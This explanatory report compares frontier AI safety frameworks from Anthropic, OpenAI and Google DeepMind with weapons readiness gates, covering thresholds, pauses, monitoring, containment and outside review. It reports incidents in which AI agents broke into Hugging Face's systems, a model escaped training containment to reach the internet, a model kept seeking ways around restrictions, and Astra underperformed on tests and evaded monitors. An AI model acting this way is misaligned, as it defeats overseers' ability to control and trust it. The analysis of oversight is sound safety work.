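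The second report, a 186-page document published on August 14, revealed that Anthropic had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It also disclosed an 11-month gap in the classifiers, the automatic filters in the chemical and biological safeguards, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. Requiring ASL-3 thus did not guarantee that every part of it worked.

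Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to doubt the value of the reports, because Anthropic was revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. His praise assumed that the company was not leaving out the most alarming information.

### How Anthropic defines the AI research threshold

AI that speeds up AI research could leave less time to prepare for every other danger the policy covers. Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" of progress.

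Progress counts as a dramatic acceleration only if Anthropic observes or expects it at twice the normal rate. If a normal year triples both computing power and training efficiency, the combined improvement is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years bring 9 × 9 = 81 times, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold improvement in one year, rather than 2 × 9 = 18.

The policy measures the doubling against both the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI and the rate it would expect now without such help. Automation must also plausibly have caused much of the increase, and the trend must be likely to lead to further acceleration.

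The first baseline excludes cases in which AI only keeps progress steady. If research would otherwise have slowed to half its old pace and AI restored it, AI would have doubled the rate, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic decided in July that this should not count, because progress might not speed up. It acknowledged that the threshold had been difficult to define.

### METR's estimate and its criticism of the August report

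METR staff spent more than 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the rate were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

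Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

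These figures are too uncertain to settle whether the policy's test is met. If the old rate is 1 and the present rate is 1.9, AI would account for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, and the rate without AI would be 1.18. The present rate would then be 1.9 times the old rate and 1.6 times the rate expected without AI (1.9 ÷ 1.18), which is less than double either one. At the top of METR's range, the present rate would be 3 and the rate without AI would be 1.4. The present rate would then be more than double both, at 3 times the old rate and about 2.1 times the rate without AI (3 ÷ 1.4).

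In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

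In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the later assessment differently, and that Anthropic seemed to her to have already crossed the threshold.

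Outsiders cannot easily decide who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help other developers move faster. That is a real danger when the evidence concerns how to speed up AI research, but because of the redactions, the public has to trust METR's judgment on the most important points.

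METR could report that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It had weaker rights in an earlier review of the August report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, although it redacted nothing.

### The November announcement and what it required

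Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors filed on November 10, announced that the company had met the threshold. The share sale it describes would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion for Anthropic at the estimated price. A week earlier, Anthropic had said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. It based its new determination on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

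One day earlier, Anthropic had said in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's expected progress. Acting on expectations makes sense for this danger because benchmark scores show that research has sped up only after the research has happened. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had missed an acceleration before. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

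The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold:

- pursue ambitious research into protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers
- keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models
- assess its models' alignment systematically, including by studying their internal workings
- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public bug bounty program combined
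- report on this work in its Risk Reports, subject to outside review

Anthropic had launched the security research projects by April. The policy sets no deadline for the rest. The detailed goals are in the roadmap, which Anthropic can revise.

Anthropic recommends that the industry as a whole do much more at this threshold. It says a developer should make a strong argument that neither teams backed by powerful states nor its own employees could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic does not commit to making this argument unilaterally. It would have to if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similar model, but it has not announced that it has such evidence.

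The announcement therefore did not oblige Anthropic to pause training, withhold a model or prove that its safeguards were adequate. Under the 2025 policy, if a model dramatically accelerated AI research, Anthropic would have had to secure it against theft by states, and to pause if it could not. But an expectation about future models might not have triggered that rule.

The duty to obtain an outside review is firmer, but it is unclear when it begins. The policy requires a full review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic has not said that any existing model has crossed it. In its plan for the threshold, Anthropic promises outside review without that condition. The company said in November that it was still "evaluating the implications". Its next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027.

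## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework met its first hard test in 2026

When Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause in February 2026, OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, still had a rule that could require the company to halt development. The rule applies when a model reaches the highest level of dangerous ability before OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for an unreleased model called Astra. It restricted work on Astra, strengthened its safeguards and released the model less than four weeks later. OpenAI also stopped work several times that year because models had got around its controls, a problem for which the framework had no threshold.

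### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI published the first version of the framework in December 2023. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI policies, summarizes it as limiting a model's release or development according to its level of risk. An early commentary, *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the separate thresholds for release and for further training. OpenAI planned to check whether its safeguards worked by rerunning the capability tests on the model with the safeguards in place. It later called this approach flawed and began examining each safeguard separately.

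The April revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps three risks. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is secret, and left persuasion to its other policies. It also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which had played no part in its decisions. The table gives simplified versions of the two remaining levels.

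| Risk | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
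| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career assistant | Outperforms human research scientists, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI's example of a generation is the advance from o1 to o3. Reaching the Critical threshold would mean making such an advance in about four weeks, which implies 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. Progress would have to be five times as fast, whereas Anthropic's threshold for AI research requires the pace to double.

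OpenAI must have security controls in place while it develops a High model, and safeguards against misuse before it releases one. If the High ability is in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also, before using the model widely inside the company, guard against it acting on its own against people's intentions. A Critical model needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development". It had not specified any in April 2025, and expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

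OpenAI also listed abilities that it wanted to study but had no thresholds for yet, including working for long periods without human direction, deliberately doing badly on tests, and undermining safeguards. Several of the failures in 2026 involved these abilities.

### Who recommends and who decides

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the scores with levels it chose in advance. Staff send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper work, such as tests by outside experts. It considers the quality of the tests as well as the scores.

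If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or changing them.

The chief executive or a designee makes the decision. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. The main check on the leadership is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can reverse a decision. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a release delay, according to the watchdog coalition Not For Private Gain (2026).

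This procedure fits releases better than training. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and any agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks by itself) that is for internal use and is a substantial advance. During training, OpenAI assesses a version of the model only if the company's forecasts suggest a severe risk before release.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its threshold for severe harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, compared with thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, in the Preparedness Framework. It adds manipulation and loss of control to the list of risks. Its highest cybersecurity tier is worded almost the same as the Preparedness Framework's Critical level but does not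 require OpenAI to halt development. It covers internal use only where a model might get around human oversight. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

### Failures during internal use

The first pause OpenAI disclosed that summer resulted from unwanted behavior in a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, reports that limited use by the company's staff revealed this behavior, which earlier tests had missed. Previous models had usually given up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Sometimes each step looked acceptable, and only the whole sequence showed that the model was doing something its users would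 not have approved.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the work as a whole and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. It had restored limited access several weeks before publishing its account.

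Weapons testers face the same problem, and the readiness scale ranks a test in real use above one in a relevant environment. OpenAI similarly concluded that tests before deployment never perfectly match actual use and must be combined with monitoring and the ability to stop. But a model that fails during internal use may act against the company's own systems or other people's, whereas a weapon usually just stops working when it fails a trial at sea.

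### The August pauses

Also in July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work before resuming it.

OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all training and testing in which Astra worked as an agent. Uncertainty about the model's abilities was enough to trigger the stricter safeguards, as it had been for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

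Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) revealed a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it trained smaller models and collected more evidence that they behaved as intended. OpenAI gave two main reasons, the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. It also said that rapid progress in its research had made the work more urgent.

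OpenAI acknowledged that it had not previously monitored every training or other run in which models used tools. Under the new system, a serious alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would add about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

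### Astra's release and the September pause

OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity and judged the safeguards good enough for release. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of that material in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent flaws, and experts watched it find and exploit previously unknown ones in a well-protected browser and operating system.

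The evidence for the safeguards was more mixed. In simulations based on the break-in, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol model tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. Because OpenAI already knew about this failure, the tests provide less evidence about new kinds of failure. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI relied on filters, monitoring and access limits to catch the rest. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI acknowledged that this restriction would also prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

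OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being noticed when testers told it to, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to sabotage a task. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol, but this is weaker evidence of good behavior because Astra is also better at avoiding flags.

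Twenty-three days after the large run restarted, on September 20, a research model got out of a restricted training environment and gained limited access to the internet, despite the stronger isolation OpenAI had introduced in August. A mechanism meant to stop it also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

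### Reviews between research, staff use and release

While that pause was under way, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines on technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" because each more capable model adds new complexity and nobody can yet argue safety as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

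OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release, and requires a review before the model moves to the next stage. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. Staff can also order a research job to stop, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

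The table combines the November rules with the September guidelines, the August monitoring rules and the decision procedure in the 2025 framework.

| Gate | Evidence | Who reviews or decides | What can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting or continuing frontier training | Safety documentation, ideally a safety case; tests of the containment | Safety, security and research teams handle serious alerts | Detected internet access, a halt order, or an alert that staff cannot dismiss within 30 minutes |
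| From research to staff use | Tests of whether the model respects instructions and restrictions | For major new agents, the Safety Advisory Group recommends and the chief executive decides | A failed alignment test; after access begins, misbehavior that monitors detect |
| From staff use to release | Capabilities Report, Safeguards Report and experience from internal use | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, the chief executive decides, and the board committee can reverse the decision | Too much remaining risk, or a delay by the board committee |

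The first gate is the biggest change. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI needed safeguards for its own research mainly when a model reached High or Critical. Now, a model that reaches the internet during training triggers an automatic stop, whatever its score. The stop doesn't depend on a manager under pressure to finish the run, but the monitors must detect the access.

The gate between research and staff use only partly addresses the problem OpenAI disclosed in July. Alignment tests can block a model that fails them, but OpenAI's existing tests missed the long-running model's failures, so these appeared only during staff use. Starting with a few users and close monitoring is therefore as important as the review.

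The written safety argument has a different weakness. OpenAI's own staff write it, and the chief executive, who decides on a release, also answers for the company's business. A safety case can at least force the company to record its assumptions, which reviewers can revisit after a failure. In September, for example, if OpenAI had tested and documented a claim that a stop order would work, reviewers could have checked it.

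### Did a threshold or an incident cause the pauses?

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had shown how urgent they were. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also noted that the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing when a model became Critical. On this account, OpenAI was following a rule it had written before the danger arose.

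OpenAI's other statements give the break-in more weight. The September 1 post says the two-week pause came after the incident and was meant to harden the training systems. In the same week as the Astra announcement, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That slowdown was already under way when OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra, so the timing supports the post's account.

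An incident was evidently enough to make OpenAI stop, most clearly in September, when it paused because containment had failed, though no model had crossed a new threshold. The earlier pause in staff access, which OpenAI disclosed in July, also followed misbehavior rather than a capability score. Nobody can tell whether a threshold alone would have been enough in August, because the break-in had already exposed the weaknesses in OpenAI's research systems.

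The threshold still led OpenAI to put tighter limits on Astra than on its other models and to announce the finding within a day. The company also told the White House that it planned to delay the release. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. OpenAI also kept the definition of Critical it had published in 2025, even though a looser reading would have been convenient.

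OpenAI was less strict about the consequences. It did not halt all development of Astra, but let work continue where the stricter controls were already in place. It also had not updated the framework before reaching Critical, although it had expected to. The company can reasonably argue that the rule required a halt only until it had specified suitable safeguards. But it wrote those safeguards after it suspected that Astra was Critical, and judged them sufficient less than four weeks later. By contrast, an official who approves a weapon at Milestone B at least knows the required level of readiness in advance.

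The break-in also exposed a gap below the Critical threshold. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on models with lower ratings, and the rule requiring a halt in development did not apply to those models. The harm the agents could cause depended on their behavior and how well OpenAI had isolated them, as well as on their skill.

Critics objected to OpenAI's security and to the company assessing itself. CPO Magazine wrote of a "seeming slack attitude toward monitoring and security" at several AI developers. The Michael Dukakis Institute credited OpenAI with disclosing facts against its own interest, but pointed out that the company had both defined the Critical level and assessed Astra against it. Outsiders could not tell how the rating compared with any other developer's.

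Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its own models did not need such a pause, because its safeguards prevented the misbehavior that might require one. Neither company was stopping development altogether. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that both were heading for stock market listings, which would make long delays more expensive. The pauses show that OpenAI was willing to accept some delay for safety, but they lasted days or weeks, so they are weak evidence about what it would do if a problem took a year to fix.

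OpenAI has begun to let outsiders check more of its work. On November 16, it announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes, conversations with employees and publication. The assessors may be able to check whether a safety argument matches what happens in training, which readers of OpenAI's announcements cannot do.

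## Whether capability thresholds can do the work of a readiness gate

A capability threshold cannot serve as a readiness gate by itself. Engineers pass a readiness gate by showing that a technology works, whereas an AI developer shows that a model is below a capability threshold by showing that it lacks a dangerous ability. Careless testing can make any model look harmless. A safety framework's safeguard requirements are more like a readiness gate, because the developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough for a model that has crossed a threshold.

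### Proving an ability and ruling one out

Testing less makes a readiness gate harder to pass but a capability threshold easier to stay under. A radar with no test results stays at a low readiness level and its program has to wait, whereas the developer of an untested AI model can go ahead unless the rules presume danger, because the model has shown no dangerous ability. Assessors can also make a readiness test too easy by accepting a mild "relevant environment", but the engineers still have to build a working prototype.

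A hypothetical calculation shows how much the quality of the testing matters. Before testing, a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. If the ability exists, testers find it with probability *d*. They never report an ability that does not exist. If they find nothing, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is:

0.5 × (1 − *d*) ÷ [0.5 × (1 − *d*) + 0.5]

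Thorough testers, with *d* at 90 percent, would bring the chance down to about 9 percent, while hurried testers, with *d* at 40 percent, would leave it at about 38 percent. Both would report finding nothing, so an official who saw only the result could not tell the two cases apart.

Unlike a radar, an AI model may also be able to recognize a test and hold back. OpenAI's Astra could underperform unnoticed when testers told it to. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on whether the model knew it was being tested and deliberately did badly.

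Developers can correct for weak tests by assuming a model is dangerous until they have good evidence that it isn't, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with Astra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that further testing might show they had crossed a threshold. When developers assume danger, poor testing leads to more protection, as it does at a readiness gate. But once no test can rule the danger out, the threshold no longer distinguishes between models, and safety depends on whether the safeguards work.

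### Google DeepMind's thresholds

Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, defines its own thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026): five "critical" levels for severe harm and two lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe harm. The April 2026 edition, version 3.1, was still the newest in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

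| Level | What the model can do or has done | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Critical: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Critical: cyberattacks | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Critical: manipulation (exploratory) | Substantially changes people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, with severe harm the likely result | 2+ |
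| Critical: acceleration of AI research | Has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | 3 |
| Critical: automation of AI research | Does all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |
| Tracked: the same weapons | Creates a material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm | Not specified |
| Tracked: stealth and situational awareness | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | Not specified |

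The security levels broadly follow RAND's scale for protecting model weights. Google added level 2+ to cover insiders and well-funded attackers other than states.

Google also sets an "alert threshold" for each critical level, to warn it if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to the model's documentation as quoted by ConductAtlas. After an alert, Google studies how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response. If it decides that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold. This is reasonable because some alerts will be false, but Google makes the decision even though it is also the company that would have to slow down.

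If Google finds that a model has reached none of the levels, it treats the risk as acceptable for further development and release. For most levels, failing to find the ability therefore counts in the model's favor. The stealth level is an exception, because a model reaches it when Google "cannot rule out" the danger.

If a model reaches one of the misuse levels, Google must judge the protections against misuse adequate before releasing the model outside the company, but not before letting staff use it or continuing to train it. Google can wait until the model reaches the level to choose specific safeguards. It may also consider what other companies offer, and can conclude that releasing one more model adds little risk if equally capable models with weak protections are already public.

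A developer might argue that releasing a weakly protected model adds little harm because other developers' models are no better protected. This argument has no counterpart at Milestone B, where an official could not justify calling a radar mature by pointing out that another navy's radar was no better. The argument makes sense for a single release, since what matters is how much harm that release adds. But if every developer reasons this way, each weakly protected model makes it easier to justify the next one.

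METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published frameworks, whose thresholds vary widely. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that Meta's threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. xAI defined catastrophic misuse as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The Korean company Naver planned to retest its models every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold, while most developers set no regular interval. Cohere, a smaller developer, left out nuclear weapons and models that act on their own because it considered the research on those dangers immature.

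### Three safeguards treated as critical technologies

Safeguards fit the readiness method much better than dangerous abilities do. A developer has to build a safeguard and make it work, so it is unproven until it is tested. Many safeguards also meet GAO's definition of a critical technology, because they are new and the model cannot meet its safety requirements without them.

The developer of a hypothetical model expects it to be able to find and exploit software flaws without human help. The model has three safeguards. Containment keeps it off the internet during training, protects its weights, and includes a command that stops it. A monitor reviews the model's actions and can interrupt them. A misuse filter blocks dangerous requests from customers. The table lists evidence that a gate could require, with roughly equivalent readiness levels.

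| Safeguard | Before training | Before staff use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Hired attackers, helped by an existing model, fail to break out of the actual training system, and the stop order works in every drill (7) | The new model also fails to break out of the systems that staff will use (7) | Outside testers fail to steal the weights from the servers that will run the public version (7) |
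| Monitor | It catches planted misbehavior in recordings of earlier models (5) | It catches planted misbehavior by the new model in copies of real tasks, even when testers tell the model to evade it (6) | It has worked during real staff use, and a manual check of unflagged work finds no serious misses (7) |
| Misuse filter | No evidence needed | It blocks dangerous requests in simulated use (5) | Outside testers with a realistic attacker's time and money fail to get past the complete system (7) |

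If the developer has passed every test in the first two columns but none in the third, it may train the model and let staff use it, but not release it. As with weapons, the result depends on the weakest critical technology. Excellent containment does not make up for an unproven filter, because a customer who gets past the filter can misuse the model without stealing the weights.

Containment has to reach level 7 before training because training already puts it to real use. It has to qualify for that level again at each later gate, because a readiness score applies only to a particular use, and the surroundings have changed. A more capable model would also be a new use, even on the same servers.

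The monitor's last test can happen only while staff are using the model, so the gate before staff use cannot require it. The US Navy had a similar problem with the *Ford*, because nobody could test the complete catapult system until it was on the ship. A developer can handle this more easily by starting with a few employees and a few harmless tasks.

The number of attacks the filter should withstand in testing depends on the success rate the developer needs to rule out. If *n* independent attacks all fail, the highest success rate *p* that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. After 300 failed attacks, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent would succeed. If criminals made 100,000 attempts, as many as 1,000 might still get through.

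Even this assumes that criminals attack in the same way as the testers. A better attacker may find a trick that works every time and share it, so a failed attack is good evidence only if the testers were skilled. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an attempt to measure that skill, in which Anthropic built an automated system for attacking its filters and compared it with the outsiders who took part in its bug bounties between April and September 2026. The goal was for the system to at least match them, and in October Anthropic recorded that goal as met. Its own staff set the goal and graded the result, but such a comparison shows assessors how demanding a test was. Weapons assessors have to judge the same thing when they decide whether an environment was "relevant".

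None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling's group examined set a measurable standard for misuse safeguards, such as a limit on how often attacks may succeed. Without such a standard, a developer decides whether its filter is good enough after seeing how well it performs.

### Readiness scales made for AI

Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, review the main attempts to adapt the readiness scale to AI. Lavin and colleagues drew up ten levels for machine learning, numbered 0 to 9, with a review by people from several disciplines at each gate. A project can move back down the scale when it runs into trouble, and a system scores no higher than its weakest essential part.

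Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, working for the European Commission's AI Watch project, kept NASA's nine levels but plotted each technology's readiness against its generality. Only narrow applications reached the highest levels. A single score for a general-purpose model therefore means little. The same model could be at level 9 for summarizing documents and far lower for running a company's accounts unsupervised.

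Vasquez and his colleagues combined these scales with a third and used a panel of language models to assign the scores. A known weakness, such as doubt about whether the developer may legally use its data, limits the score however good the other evidence is. A final reviewer can lower the panel's score but cannot raise it above that limit. They tested the method on graduate theses, which are very different from frontier models, but the restriction on the reviewer would suit a safety gate. A chief executive could then delay a release the assessors had approved but could not approve one they had rejected.

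The 2025 proposal for military AI comes from an Air Force officer's and an intelligence scholar's side of the problem. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that an AI system could reach level 7 in a field demonstration and still fail when it meets conditions unlike its training data. They would add five criteria, each with a minimum standard:

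- alignment, or whether the system keeps to its commanders' aims and limits
- justified confidence, or whether broad testing supports trust in it
- governance, including audits and a way to shut it down
- data readiness
- human readiness, such as whether operators know when to distrust it

Vasquez's group describes related case studies in which commercial systems at technology readiness level 9 scored as low as level 1 once assessors considered risks specific to AI.

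Most of these scales measure how useful and dependable a system is. On such a scale, a model that reliably wrote working malware would score higher than one that often failed, so a high score could be a reason to hold the model back. Browne and Bailey come closest to measuring danger, because a weapon that attacked unauthorized targets would fail on alignment, but they limit their proposal to narrow systems under human supervision. A system could also pass their alignment test because nobody had seen it break a rule, which again depends on how thoroughly the testers looked.

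The scales would be more useful for scoring safeguards, because assessors want to know how well those work. A misuse filter, for example, is usually a machine learning system too, and it can fail on requests unlike those in its training data.

### When the gate falls

A weapons program reaches Milestone B before it spends most of its development money and before the complete weapon exists. A model's dangerous abilities appear during training, so by the time its developer can test them, the developer has already paid for much of the training and the model may be able to attack the systems around it. A gate just before release would come too late to prevent theft of the weights or harm during internal use.

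Google requires a full capability assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, though it may skip this for low-risk access by a few trusted testers. Later versions need another assessment only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. Google also says it manages risk throughout development, and its rules for AI research and loss of control cover high-risk internal use. Its detailed requirements are still firmest at release.

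A developer can act earlier by testing at intervals during training, as Anthropic's policy once required after each fourfold increase in effective compute, or by looking for simpler abilities that come before the dangerous one. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) recommends that standards bodies draw up a common list of these "precursory capabilities" and that developers prepare safety cases at set milestones in development. For a cyberattack, the list might include finding a flaw, writing a program that exploits it and recovering from a failed attempt. Either method can miss an ability that appears suddenly.

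Safeguards have an advantage here, because a developer can test containment before the dangerous model exists. The hired attackers in the invented example need only an existing model. The developer can therefore set a gate before training without accurately forecasting what the training will produce, but still has to allow a margin for a more capable model.

### Who picks the tests and who may overrule them

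The Columbia submarine program showed how much the result of a readiness assessment depends on the list of things to assess. In AI, the developer writes that list, defines the thresholds and chooses the tests. Of the twelve frameworks in the 2025 study, nine had no process for finding kinds of risk that the developer had not thought of, and the other three barely mentioned one. OpenAI's first framework had promised a team for this purpose.

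Outside reviewers have also found it hard to connect an AI assessment to a decision, whereas a weapons assessment, even a flawed one, is written for a known decision. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 could not scheme against its users or developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers could not tell whether Google had used the safety case in deciding to release the model or had meant it only as research. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual model card, apparently breaking promises to governments.

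It is also unclear who makes the decision at Google. Version 2.0 of its framework named three internal councils. Version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", and version 3.1 still uses that phrase. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall but its governance section "thin". In August 2026, Darth Sahara reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* that 90 of the people who assess Gemini's risks would move from DeepMind to the part of Google that handles public policy and government relations. The move could make the assessors more independent of the people who build the models, but their new managers have an interest in how Google looks to governments.

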